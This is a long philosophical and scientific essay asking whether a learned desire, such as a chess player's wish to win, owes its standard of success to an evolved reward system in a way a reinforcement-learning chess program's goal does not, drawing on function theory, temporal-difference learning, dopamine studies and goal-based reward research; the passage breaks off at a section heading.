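# Do Learned Human Desires Get Their Standards from an Evolved Reward System?

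## The question and the ideas it depends on

People have to learn to want to win at chess. Computer programs can also learn to win at chess, from a number that rises when they win. Philosophers, biologists and AI researchers disagree about whether the person and the program then have goals in the same sense. Those who see a deep difference usually argue that evolution shaped human beings but not the program. However, chess is only about fifteen centuries old, so natural selection has had little chance to favour people for wanting to win at it. Any contribution evolution makes to that desire is indirect, through its effect on how people learn, and the dispute is about what this contribution amounts to.

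Suppose a woman learned chess at seven from her aunt, who gave her a sweet for every game she won. The sweets stopped long ago, but she now plays strangers online at midnight, for no prize, and minds losing. We'll call her the player. Suppose also that a chess program starts with random moves and plays millions of games against copies of itself. Its engineers score each finished game as 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and -1 for a loss. A learning procedure repeatedly adjusts the program to make moves that tended to lead to wins more likely, and the program eventually beats any human.

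Computer scientists call this reinforcement learning. The points are the program's reward. The reward function is the rule that determines how much reward each outcome yields, here a table with three entries. The reward signal is the reward as it arrives during training, and it drives the changes to the program. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) contrasts this kind of training with that of an image classifier, which receives the correct label after every picture. The chess program receives a new position and a score, but not the correct move. A quiet move may bring no immediate reward and still make a win possible twenty moves later, so the training procedure has to divide credit for the win among the moves that came before it.

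Brains seem to have something comparable. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes the researcher Steve Byrnes's proposal that the brain has a learning subsystem, which can learn almost anything during a lifetime, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem, which supplies the reward signals. In his account, the taste of sugar rewarded the seven-year-old in roughly the way points reward the program.

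The phrase "wants to win at chess" makes the two cases seem more alike than they are. According to *Artificial superintelligence and its limits*, a paper on machine agency, DeepMind's AlphaZero, which is such a program, has the desire to bring the pieces on a board into a winning position but lacks the desire to win chess matches. If it had the wider desire, and suitable beliefs about the world, it would try to talk people into playing, as the player does. But a narrow goal can still have a standard of success, and the argument from evolution concerns that standard.

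### The dispute in steps

1. Natural selection gave the traits of organisms their functions, and a function brings a standard with it: a heart that stops pumping has failed at something. No such history lies behind a machine's goals, so they have no standard of their own.
2. People learn most of their desires. Natural selection did not favour anyone for wanting to win at chess.
3. The player's desire and the program's goal both came from learning that reward drives. If the missing evolutionary history leaves the program's goal without a standard, it leaves the player's desire without one. If learning can give the player's desire a standard, it can do the same for the program's goal.
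4. Human learning has a standard of success only because natural selection produced the reward system that drives it. The player's desire gets its standard, and with it its content, from there.
5. A designer wrote the program's reward function. The program has nothing evolved to draw on, and its goal has at most a standard on loan from the designer.

Steps 2 and 3 are the parity argument. Step 4 is the evolved-source claim, and step 5 is the conclusion its defenders draw about machines. That conclusion needs a further premise, because someone could accept that human desires get their standard from evolution and still hold that machines get theirs in some other way.

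Versions of step 1 are easy to find in current writing on AI. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that today's systems have "acquired preferences" but no "inherent values", because users select them for usefulness and nothing has selected them for survival. The philosopher Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, thinks the word "goal" covers two different concepts. Evolved creatures have bundles of drives tied to a self and its preservation, whereas digital systems have narrow targets that depend on context. One of his readers objected that AI agents already pursue goals over increasingly long periods. This is a fair objection to calling the targets narrow, but it doesn't show that the standard is the machine's own. A target could be broad and long-lasting and still belong to the machine no more than a destination belongs to a car.

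Heylighen also concedes much to the other side. He describes an animal's inner mechanisms of choice as stand-ins for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it. He says that in humans, learned associations, beliefs and social norms supplement these inborn mechanisms. He also counts reinforcement learning, in both brains and artificial networks, as a stand-in of this sort. If so, the player and the program have both gone through a selective process. His contrast then has to rest on what lies behind that process, so he needs something like step 4.

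Several sources support the premise that people learn most of their desires. Even Papineau (2016), who defends the evolutionary approach, remarks in *Teleosemantics* that no genes were selected to foster his desire for a new iPhone. The AI researcher Alex Turner, who writes as TurnTrout, makes an engineering argument. No one can predict where in a neural network a learned concept will end up, so no one can write a circuit in advance that detects and rewards it. The genome faces the same obstacle with the cortex. It can attach reward to signals at predictable places, such as the cells of the retina, but not to the thought of a friend or of checkmate. Turner at first put the chance that genes reach several interesting mental events below 4 percent. By October 2024 he had raised it to 30 percent, though even if genes do reach some such events, thoughts about chess are unlikely to be among them.

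Even if genes cannot specify the desire, as he argues, they can still specify the simpler reward circuitry that produces desires, and defenders of the evolved-source claim build on that. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) contrast AI, where the engineer provides the reward function, with organisms, whose motivation researchers trace back to evolution over many generations. They find that even theories that derive reward from the body's need to keep temperature, water and the like within bounds rely on evolution to explain where the bounds came from.

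So the reward comes from outside the learner in both cases. *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* gives a human programmer and natural selection as two examples of the outside influence an agent needs to acquire desires it cannot derive from those it has. Butlin observes that every real learning mechanism comes from natural selection or intelligent designers. He takes this as a reason to be more confident that learning sets standards, and he does not suggest that design does this less well. A defender of step 5 therefore has to do more than point out that the two influences differ, and explain why one gives the learner a standard of its own and the other does not.

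### Content and thin norms

The content of a mental state is what the state is about. A belief that spring is coming is about spring coming. The content of a desire is the state of affairs that would satisfy it, so the content of the player's desire is that she wins. She may also want to beat the world champion and never do it, but that desire is just as definite. Content is puzzling partly because a desire can be about an event that never happens, whereas ordinary physical relations hold only between things that exist.

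Mental states with content can be judged against a standard. We count beliefs as true or false, and desires as satisfied or unsatisfied. Philosophers call this feature normativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains that these norms are descriptive, so no claim about what anyone ought to do follows from them without further premises. Butlin uses "norm" in a similarly broad way, for any non-arbitrary standard of correct or incorrect, better or worse. Such a standard can apply to something that is not an agent and wants nothing, such as a heart, which can do its work badly. None applies to a glacier grinding down a valley, because nothing counts as its doing this well or badly.

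The question about the program is thin in the same way. It is whether losing a game is a failure, like a heart stopping, or just something that happens, like a glacier melting before it reaches the sea. Calling the loss a failure doesn't imply that the program minds, that the loss is bad for it, or that anyone owes it anything.

### Functions as selected effects

Those who want to explain such standards without assuming that minds already exist usually turn to biological function. Hearts regularly pump blood and make a thumping sound, and a doctor can make use of both effects, but only pumping is what hearts are for. The selected-effects theory explains the difference by history. Ancestral animals whose hearts pumped well left more descendants because of the pumping, while the sound was a by-product. Pumping therefore helps explain why hearts exist today. On this theory, a trait's function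 is the effect for which natural selection favoured earlier traits of its kind.

In the 1970s the philosopher Larry Wright proposed, roughly, that a thing's function is whatever it does that explains why it is there. But a man who grips a live electric pole may be unable to let go because of the current. His grip then conducts the current and persists because it does, yet we wouldn't say that conducting electricity is the grip's function. Wright later amended his account, and others, including Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander, required a history of selection, so that an effect doesn't count as a function just because it sustains its cause.

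Something whose function depends on its history can keep that function after losing the ability to perform it. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, which is why we can call it diseased. Something can also have a function that it rarely performs. Papineau gives the example of sperm, whose function is fertilisation even though nearly all of them die without fertilising anything. By the same reasoning, a player who loses nine games in ten could still have a desire whose function is to bring about wins.

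In *Biological functions are causes, not effects*, García-Valdecasas and Deacon (2023) argue against the selected-effects theory, though they grant that it is the most widely accepted historical account of function. Another school, which goes back to Robert Cummins, holds that a part's function is what it currently contributes to what the whole system does. The selected-effects theory is still the natural starting point because step 1 of the dispute depends on it or on something close to it.

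### Why functions help to explain error

A theory of content, which explains what mental states are about, has to rule out some of their causes, and causation alone can't do this. Suppose you glimpse crumpled paper blowing down the street and take it for a cat. If a mental state were about whatever causes it, your thought would be about cats or crumpled paper, and you would have made no mistake. The same reasoning would make every other apparent error correct.

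Functions can explain how a signal can be false, because a thing can have a function and fail to perform it. Papineau illustrates this with the alarm calls of vervet monkeys. Suppose that clouds and aircraft set off most "eagle" calls. The call still means eagle, because looking up helps a monkey only when there is an eagle, and this benefit explains why monkeys look up when they hear it. The calls set off by clouds and aircraft are therefore false.

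For desires, the problem is to identify which of their many effects satisfies them. The player's desire to win causes wins, but it also causes losses, late nights and tension with her husband. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions theories on which a desire's biological function is to bring about its own satisfaction, and Papineau holds a view of this kind. He writes that the specific job of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and that the desire has done this job even if the stomach then fails. Survival is a later effect and is not what the desire is about. The evolved-source claim therefore need not imply that the player secretly wants descendants. Its defenders can say that she simply wants to win, and that evolution explains why winning is what satisfies her desire.

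But "job" here means selected effect, and the desire to win at chess has no history of genetic selection, so it has a job only if selection within learning also counts. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that several leading defenders of the approach allow functions that come from learning, but that nobody has settled how wide the class of functions should be. The same uncertainty affects the debate about language models. *Does ChatGPT have a mind?* (2024) concludes that such models have robust internal representations and that the existing sceptical challenges fail, whereas *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that current models have serious trouble meeting the requirement of a selection history.

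### Three meanings of "source"

To call evolution the source of the player's desire could be to answer any of three questions:

- What caused the desire?
- What fixes its content, making it a desire to win and not, say, a desire for sweets?
- What would justify it, making it worth having or worth acting on?

Answering the question about causes does not settle the question about content. Sweets helped to cause the player's desire, but she does not play for sweets. Another player, who learned without sweets from a brother he was desperate to beat, may want the same thing she wants. Tracing the causes back to evolution does not help either, because evolution is part of the causal history of everything a human body does, including hiccups and mistakes. It helped to cause the heart's thump just as much as its pumping, and the thump has no function. So if evolution produced the reward system, and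 the reward system produced the desire, nothing yet follows about what would satisfy the desire.

What caused a desire does not settle whether it is justified, either. An aunt with a bag of sweets got the player started, but that neither supports nor undermines the hours the player now spends playing. Even if evolution had selected for a desire directly, that would not justify it. Heylighen traces the human appetite for dominance to competition among our ancestors, but the would-be emperors he mentions could not have defended a coup by citing that competition. Similarly, the program's goal is not good just because its designer chose the reward function that produced it.

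The dispute between the parity argument and the evolved-source claim is about content. Both sides can accept that genes build a reward system, which shapes learning, which in turn produces the desire. Neither side has to decide whether chess is worth playing. They disagree about whether the evolutionary origin of this process is what makes winning, and nothing else, count as the player's success. According to the selected-effects theory, a causal history can set a standard only if an effect was the reason for selection. The heart is known to have such a history, but defenders of the evolved-source claim have to show that a standard set for the reward system also applies to the desire to win at chess, which no ancestor had.

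## How reward learning produces new wants and how much of the reward signal is innate

The mathematics of reinforcement learning seems to connect the evolved reward system to desires like the player's. Something that has never been rewarding, such as a checkmate, can gain value because it tends to come before a reward, and all of that value comes from the later rewards. If evolution fixed those rewards, every learned want traces back to evolution. There is good evidence that brains learn in roughly this way, though researchers dispute the details. The evidence that evolution fixed the rewards is weaker, and most of it concerns food and water.

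### How value spreads back from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the value of a situation is the total reward that the learner can expect from then on, with later rewards counting for less:

V = expected total of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 when it comes next, 0.9 one step later and 0.81 a step after that. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* describes a reinforcement learner's behaviour as maximising this discounted sum.

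A learner cannot see the future, so it has to estimate values from experience. Temporal-difference learning, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the 1980s, corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. Suppose the learner passes from situation s to situation s′ and receives reward r on the way:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

new V(s) = old V(s) + αδ

The prediction error, δ, is the reward received plus the value of what now lies ahead, minus the value the learner had expected. The learning rate, α, determines how much of the error goes into the new estimate.

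Suppose a light comes on at unpredictable moments and a drop of juice worth 1 always follows. Let the learning rate be 0.5 and, for simplicity, let γ be 1. The light starts with a value of 0. When the first drop arrives, the error is 1 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises by half of that, to 0.5. The second drop produces an error of 0.5 and raises the value to 0.75. The third produces an error of 0.25 and raises it to 0.875. With more drops, the light's value approaches 1 and the error at the juice approaches 0, because the learner comes to expect the juice.

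Meanwhile, an error appears when the light comes on, because the learner can't predict the light and goes from expecting nothing to expecting juice. As the surprise moves from the juice to the light, this error grows from 0.5 on the second trial to 0.75 on the third and 0.875 on the fourth.

Once the light's value has reached 1, a tone starts to sound before it. No reward arrives when the light comes on, but the error is still 0 + 1 − 0 = 1, because the formula adds the light's value just as it would add a reward. The tone's value then rises to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, as the light's did earlier. In the player's case, sweets could have given value to checkmate, checkmate to a strong attack, and a strong attack to the opening moves that lead to one.

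Then the juice stops, while the tone and the light continue as before.

| Trials without juice | Value of the light | Value of the tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.313 |
| 5 | 0.031 | 0.188 |

The light loses half its value on every trial. The tone loses no value on the first trial, because the light still has its old value when it comes on, but after that the tone's value falls as the light's does.

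The same dependence holds for longer chains. Once learning has settled, the light's value equals the juice's, and the tone's value is γ times that. In a chain of any length, we can replace each later value with the next reward plus the discounted value after it, until only rewards are left. Every learned value is therefore a sum of rewards, weighted by how likely and how distant they are. Doubling all the rewards would double every value, and setting them all to zero would eventually bring every value to zero.

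The formal argument for the evolved-source claim is that learning can transfer value, as from juice to a light or from sweets to checkmates, but cannot create it. If evolution determined which events are rewarding and by how much, then all learned value originally came from evolution.

But the mathematics also applies to the chess program, whose values all come from its table of three scores, so it gives no reason to treat people and programs differently. Nor does assigning a value of 0.875 to a light settle whether the animal wants the light, the juice or relief from thirst. A defender who uses the sum to support the evolved-source claim must also show that the rewards come from evolution and that the source of a value determines what the want is about.

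### Dopamine and the prediction error

The best-known evidence that brains learn in this way comes from the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz, who has recorded from thousands of neurons in rhesus monkeys, one at a time. *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015) reviews the field. His most famous recordings, from the 1990s, are of midbrain neurons that release the chemical messenger dopamine. A monkey saw a light or heard a sound shortly before receiving each drop of fruit juice. At first the neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkey had learned what the cue meant, they fired at the cue and no longer responded to the juice. If the experimenters then withheld the juice, firing fell below its normal rate at about the time it was due.

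In 1997 Schultz and the theorists Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that δ behaves this way. In the example above, the error is positive when the juice arrives on the first trial, positive when the light comes on once the animal has learned, and negative when the juice fails to arrive. A signal that registered only juice would not move to the light, and one that registered only surprise would not fall when the juice was missing.

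Measurements of dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens, to which many of these neurons project, broadly agree. *Disentangling the role of NAc D1 and D2 cells in hedonic eating* reports that some researchers have found release at the reward early in learning and at the cue later, while others have found it at both even in trained animals. The paper suggests that differences in the task and in the exact part of the region measured may explain the conflicting results.

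A larger dispute began in 2022, when Huijeong Jeong and colleagues proposed that dopamine supports learning that works backwards from a reward to what came before it. In temporal-difference learning, the animal in effect estimates how much juice will follow the light. On their account, known as ANCCR, it estimates how reliably the light came before the juice. These estimates can differ greatly. If juice follows the light only ten times in a hundred but never comes without it, the light is followed by juice 10% of the time, while juice is preceded by the light every time.

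Qian and colleagues designed an experiment to decide between these accounts. They weakened the link between a cue and its reward by giving animals extra rewards. The link weakened more when the extra rewards came without any cue than when they followed a different cue, and the researchers took this as evidence for forward-looking learning. *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* replies that the animals may have treated the two cues as one. If some cue comes before every reward, a general association between cues and rewards survives and protects the original one. An animal that learns by looking backwards could then behave the same way, so the result does not decide between the accounts.

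*Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* raises a separate challenge. It found that, across many conditions, the amount mice learned from each reward was proportional to the time between rewards. If one mouse waits ten times as long between rewards as another, it learns about ten times as much from each one, so after an hour both have learned about the same. In the worked example, the animal learns something from each drop of juice, so more drops in an hour mean more learning in that hour. A rule with a fixed learning rate for each trial cannot produce the result in mice, although a backward-looking model can.

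The dispute weakens the evolved-source claim less than it might seem to. In the backward-looking account, rewards still trigger the learning, so whatever fixed the rewards would still shape every learned want. However, defenders of the evolved-source claim can no longer assume that the brain stores sums of expected future reward. Their case would be stronger if they based it on the fact, accepted by both sides, that learning depends on reward.

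### Wants that outlast their rewards

The table of falling values fits the player poorly. If each win without a sweet halved the value of winning, ten such wins would leave less than a thousandth of it. Her sweets stopped long ago, and she still minds losing after many more wins than that.

In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that adult motives often outlast their origins like this. One of his examples is a man who first went to sea to earn a living, later became a wealthy banker, and still longs for the sea. Allport called this the functional autonomy of motives. He meant that the motive now continues without the need that started it, and he was not using "functional" in the selected-effects sense.

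Experiments on rats support part of this. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, asks whether animals come to value the things they learn to seek for their own sake, or only as means to rewards such as food. He relies most on an experiment by Parkinson and colleagues, who showed rats a visual cue followed by sugar water. They then gave the rats sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them sick, so the sugar water lost its appeal. When the rats were later given a lever that turned on the cue but delivered nothing to drink, they pressed it. Rigoli concludes that the rats valued the cue for itself, because they no longer wanted the sugar water, the only reward it could have led to.

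The temporal-difference rule can explain this. A cue loses value when it appears and less reward follows than the rat expected. Making the sugar water sickening produces no such shortfall at the cue, so the cue keeps its old value. A rat that reasoned from cue to sugar water to sickness would have left the lever alone.

Behaviour can also outlast its reward through habit. Rigoli notes that after long but not short training, animals keep performing an action even when its outcome has lost its worth. This persistence doesn't require a want. A man who flips a light switch out of habit during a power cut doesn't want to flip a dead switch. The rats in Parkinson's experiment are better evidence of a want, because they began pressing the lever only after the sugar water had lost its appeal and could not have been following an old habit.

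Distance from the original reward also seems to matter. In work by Rescorla, animals learned that a light came before food and then that a tone came before the light. After the food lost its value, they stopped responding to the light but kept responding to the tone. Rigoli infers that the light was still partly a means to food, whereas the tone had become fully independent. He adds that nobody has yet tested whether animals would work to obtain such a tone, so the result applies to reflex-like responses and may not extend to wants.

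None of this goes as far as Allport did. If an animal repeatedly encounters a learned reward and nothing innately rewarding ever follows, the learned reward gradually stops motivating it. Conditioned responses can come back in a new place or after a delay, and Rigoli thinks learned rewards might too, but researchers have not tested this systematically. The player has won thousands of times without getting sweets, so if her desire faded as the rats' did, it should be gone.

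One explanation is that other innate rewards took over from the sweets. Rigoli counts social motives as innate rewards and, more tentatively, curiosity and a taste for novelty. The aunt's praise or the pleasure of a new position may have kept the player going. But someone who looks hard enough can find an innate reward behind almost any activity, so this explanation needs independent evidence in each case.

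The other explanation is that winning has become a reward for her in its own right. Rigoli argues that value acquired through learning can enter the reward function itself. In the rule, a number that began as part of V would then become part of r. This would matter considerably for the evolved-source claim, because the sum of rewards behind her other learned values would include one that did not come from evolution.

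Allport's observation does not refute the evolved-source claim, however, because it concerns what keeps a motive going, while the claim concerns what satisfies it. On the selected-effects theory, function depends on history, so a desire could persist without its original reward and still owe its content to that reward. But if learning can add rewards to the reward function, the premise that evolution fixed the rewards needs examination.

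### Rewards that depend on the body's needs

Nobody who studies reward closely seems to believe the simplest version of that premise, which is that people are born with a table like the chess program's, with one number for sugar, another for pain, and so on. Schultz observes that the eye has receptors for light and the tongue has receptors for taste, but no receptor responds to reward as such. He therefore defines a reward by its effect on behaviour, as anything that makes an individual come back for more. Winning at chess meets this definition for the player, whether or not her genes have anything to do with chess. Schultz does hold that the ultimate function of rewards is evolutionary fitness, but this is a claim about why animals have rewards at all, and it does not specify which things are rewards.

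In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield describe a related puzzle, the reward paradox. In a video game, points arrive through their own channel, but an animal in nature gets only sensations, such as the taste of an apple, and its brain has to work out what they are worth. Their worth also changes, since a hamburger is worth more to a hungry person than to one who has just eaten.

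For bodily needs there is a precise theory of how the brain might do this. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, begin with the body's setpoints, the ideal levels of water, glucose, temperature and so on. They define drive, D, as a measure of how far the body is from all its setpoints together:

D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

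Each h is a current level, each h* is its setpoint, and n and m are numbers that determine how steeply drive rises with distance. The reward from an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive:

r = D before − D after

If n = 4 and m = 2, the drive of an animal that lacks only water is the square of its shortfall. If it is 6 units short and drinks 1 unit, drive falls from 36 to 25 and the reward is 11. If it is 2 units short, the same drink takes drive from 4 to 1 and the reward is 3. If it has no shortfall, the drink raises drive from 0 to 1, which is a punishment of 1. Hunger also reduces the reward from drinking. An animal that is 6 units short of both food and water gets a reward of only about 7 from the same drink, instead of 11. Keramati and Gutkin use this part of the formula to explain their remark that nobody plays chess on an empty stomach.

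They also prove that an animal that maximises this kind of reward keeps its body as close as possible to its setpoints, provided that it discounts the future. The idea is easiest to see in discrete steps. Each reward is a fall in drive, so the discounted total of rewards is

D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The animal cannot change D₀, its drive at the start, so it can increase this total only by reducing the discounted sum of later drives, which means staying near the setpoints. In this theory, discounting keeps an animal from putting off meeting its needs. If γ were 1, all the drives except the first and last would cancel out, and an animal could nearly die of thirst without lowering its total, as long as it drank in the end.

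The theory also has to explain why reward often arrives before the need is met. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water into the mouth for one group and directly into the stomach for the other. Animals in the first group switched to the yellow key and gradually stopped once they had drunk enough. Animals in the second group never switched, although the same amount of water was reaching their bodies. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that reward depends on an estimate, based on taste and feel, of what the drink will do for the body. Satiety depended on the total amount of water, whichever route it took.

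*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to dopamine responses that depend on both the taste and whether the animal has an appetite for sodium.

Defenders of the evolved-source claim can accept most of this. Although no object has a fixed reward, the setpoints and the rule that turns distance from them into reward can still be innate. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that evolution tunes the setpoints and the parameters n and m. Even so, learning affects the reward signal early. They allow that animals may learn, rather than inherit, the link between how a food tastes and what it does for the body.

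Rats have to learn that food is worth less when they are full. Rigoli describes an experiment in which Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, and then fed some of them until they were full. As long as the lever delivered nothing, the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. The full rats stopped only after pressing had brought them food in that state.

### Goals that act as rewards

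A drink brings the body's water level closer to a setpoint, but no bodily quantity plays that role for a chess win. Juechems and Summerfield propose that people form further setpoints as they learn, for things like financial security, moral worth or professional status, and that reward is whatever reduces the distance to one of these. On their account, a schoolgirl who decides to become a lawyer finds passing an exam rewarding because it brings her closer to that goal. She does not choose the goal by comparing the total reward of every possible career, which would be impossible to calculate.

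Suppose the player, who is rated 1900, decides she wants a rating of 2000. On this proposal, a win that takes her to 1912 is rewarding because it reduces the distance to her goal from 100 points to 88. If she is playing her small niece and wants the child to enjoy the game, her goal may be to lose without being obvious about it. Losing is then the rewarding outcome, so the same evolved brain can produce opposite rewards from the same position on the board, depending on her goal.

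*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) distinguishes choosing a goal from pursuing it. When choosing, people weigh benefits against drawbacks, and innate rewards could have the most influence on that comparison. Once people commit to a goal, they mainly value progress towards it. A defender of the evolved-source claim could therefore argue that evolved rewards govern which goals people choose, even if the chosen goal then determines what they find rewarding.

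Brain imaging gives the setpoint proposal some support. In a study by Juechems and colleagues, people stocked a virtual zoo with lions and elephants, and their earnings depended on whichever animal they had fewer of. Someone with two lions and six elephants earned two units. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain, tracked how much each choice restored the balance rather than how many animals the zoo held. But the animals were eventually converted into money, as Juechems and Summerfield acknowledge, so the study shows that the brain can track distance to a goal but doesn't show that reaching the goal was rewarding in itself.

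A more direct test is whether people can learn from an outcome that is rewarding only because they were told to aim for it. In *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2025), people had to learn by trial and error which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer produced "+1" and a wrong one "+0". In other blocks, people saw two abstract patterns before every trial, one labeled "Goal" and the other "Nongoal". A correct answer then produced the goal pattern, and a wrong one produced the nongoal pattern.

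In an experiment with 54 participants, people learned from the patterns, but less well than from points, even when a block had just one goal pattern. Their learning got worse as the number of goal patterns rose from one to four. They recognised the goal patterns about as accurately as the points, so the difficulty was not in telling success from failure. Molinaro and Collins think that holding a goal in mind uses working memory, the small store of information people keep active while they think, and leaves less of it for learning.

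In a second experiment, with 51 participants, every block used eight simple figures, four of them goals. In some blocks one feature was enough to identify the goals; for example, all of them were solid. In others, participants had to combine shape, colour and filling. They learned better when one feature was enough, although the number of goals was the same and each appeared equally often. Molinaro and Collins conclude that people try to compress their goals into a simple rule, which they can apply with little effort. They suggest that a chess novice does something similar when moving from particular winning positions to a maxim such as "control the center squares".

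The most important result about what is innate comes from one of their supplementary experiments, in which people learned even though the goal patterns changed on every trial. In the worked example, the light gained value because juice had followed it before. A pattern seen for the first time has no such history, so by that rule it would have a value of 0, its arrival would produce no error, and nobody would learn from it. An instruction had made the pattern work as a reward without the slow pairing that gave the light its value.

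Rigoli doubts that instructions like these create new ends. A participant may care about the pattern only as a means to something else, such as feeling capable, escaping boredom or pleasing the experimenter, and some of these may be innate rewards. To rule this out, which nobody has done, researchers would need to remove the appeal of approval, as lithium chloride removed the appeal of sugar water, and see whether people still learned from the patterns. But even if Rigoli is right, the innate part of the reward is connected to the task only indirectly, because the experimenter decided which pattern would earn approval, even if evolution may have made approval rewarding.

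Rigoli finds better evidence for new ends in studies of children. In one study, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. The children then watched other children receive discs, without seeing what they did to earn them. Afterwards, the discs did improve their performance. The children had never seen anyone exchange a disc for anything, so Rigoli concludes that they had adopted the other children's end. A wish to have what other children have might also explain the result, and that wish could be innate. If so, an innate wish can lead children to want plastic discs or anything else that is popular.

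Some theorists go further and put goals before rewards. Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025), in *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, define a goal as a ranking of the kinds of experience an agent might have. A hungry rat in a maze ranks routes by how likely they are to reach food, and treats equally likely routes as the same. They argue that animals typically have no true reward function for researchers to discover, because what is rewarding depends on the goal of the moment. A chess program differs because its designer supplies the scores. However, putting goals before rewards leaves open where the goals come from, which limits what the argument can show about evolution. In their own example, the rat ranks the routes as it does because it is hungry, and hunger is among the most clearly innate drives.

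### What an evolved capacity for goals can explain

The capacity to turn goals into rewards probably evolved too, as Molinaro and Collins (2023) accept in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*. Rigoli suggests that it might have been useful because working out every consequence of every action is impossible in chess and was probably no easier in hunting. An animal that treats a reliable sign of food as worth having for its own sake doesn't need to calculate any further. Adopting other people's goals may also have made it easier to cooperate with them.

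The reply is plausible, and it would explain why people have learned ends. But accepting it means giving up the claim that evolution fixed the rewards. In another of their 2025 experiments, Molinaro and Collins varied whether a pattern kept its label from trial to trial. When the labels changed, the same pattern could be the goal on one trial and the thing to avoid on another. People then learned less well, but the label still determined what counted as success. Nothing in their evolutionary history distinguished one pattern from the other. Evolution may explain why an adopted goal can drive learning, but which outcome drives it depends on the goal the person has adopted.

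In their 2023 review, Molinaro and Collins similarly find it hard to reconcile the variety of things people find rewarding, from Sudoku to finishing a race, with the pace of evolution. This is a good argument against a separate evolved reward for each activity, but not against an evolved general capacity, which can produce any number of particular rewards, much as one capacity for language allows people to speak thousands of languages. Evolution may explain why children can learn to talk, but it does not explain why a particular word means what it does. Similarly, an evolved general capacity would not by itself explain why someone finds Sudoku rewarding.

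No one yet knows how people arrive at their goals. Juechems and Summerfield point out that if reward is itself progress towards a goal, explaining goals by reward alone would be circular. They consider whether people build complex goals step by step from simpler needs, and whether friends and advertisers supply many of them, but they admit that they do not know and suspect that the process is partly arbitrary. If people build all their goals from bodily needs, a chain of means and ends would lead from the player's desire back to something evolved. But if some goals are arbitrary, they have no such chain, and only the capacity to have them goes back to evolution.

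Defenders of the evolved-source claim can still fall back on this capacity. They can say that its job is to make people pursue whatever goals they adopt, and that the player's desire gets its standard from that job. The sum of rewards seemed to support a different claim, that evolution supplied the value and learning only passed it on. In the new claim, evolution supplies a mechanism for pursuing goals, but the goal comes from something else. An engineer could also build a program that accepts new goals and rewards itself for progress towards them, so the mechanism alone would not set people apart from machines. The defenders' case then depends on whether an evolved mechanism can give its own standard to a goal that did not evolve.

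## Theories that define desire by reward

The reward system may not only cause the player's desire to win at chess but also be part of what makes her state a desire. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed this in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and he and Nomy Arpaly developed the idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). On their theory, to want something for its own sake is to have a reward system that responds to it in a certain way. This links wanting to reward very closely, but whether the link supports the evolved-source claim depends on which part of the reward system the desire belongs to and on whether the theory requires any appeal to evolution.

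### Why a readiness to act is not enough

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory defines desire by action. On this theory, to want tea is to be disposed to get some, and any pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. In 1993 the philosopher Warren Quinn described an apparent counterexample, a man who turns on every radio he comes across. He isn't hoping to hear music or news, gets no pleasure from it, and can't give a reason for it. He is disposed to turn on radios, but it seems wrong to say that he wants to. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* (Pober 2024) treats the case as a reason to look for a theory on which desires typically cause action but are not simply dispositions to act.

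Habits raise the same problem. In *Can machines have desires?*, Tan imagines a man who tends to leave the refrigerator door open because he is so intent on his snack. He never wanted it open, and he is annoyed when the milk goes bad. Some desires also seem to have no matching disposition. Arpaly and Schroeder give the example of wanting someone to love you no matter what you do, a desire you can't act on.

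Some philosophers think the man who turns on radios lacks a desire because he sees nothing good in what he does. Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker, in *The Nature of Desire* (edited by Lauria and Deonna, 2017), reply that his behaviour would be just as baffling if he did think it good. They suggest that he lacks wider dispositions, such as a tendency to make long-term plans that involve radios. If they are right, the case refutes the simplest action theory but not a richer one that includes such dispositions.

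Defining desire by pleasure has its own difficulties. Tan describes a 1991 experiment by Lamb and colleagues in which heroin addicts in a hospital could earn a dose of morphine by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did so for doses as small as 3.75 milligrams, which gave them no pleasure and they rated as worthless, but not for salt water. This is good evidence that people can want something without enjoying it. It gives less support to the reward theory in particular, because an action theorist can also say that the addicts wanted the drug, since they worked hard to get it.

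### Desire as a standing connection

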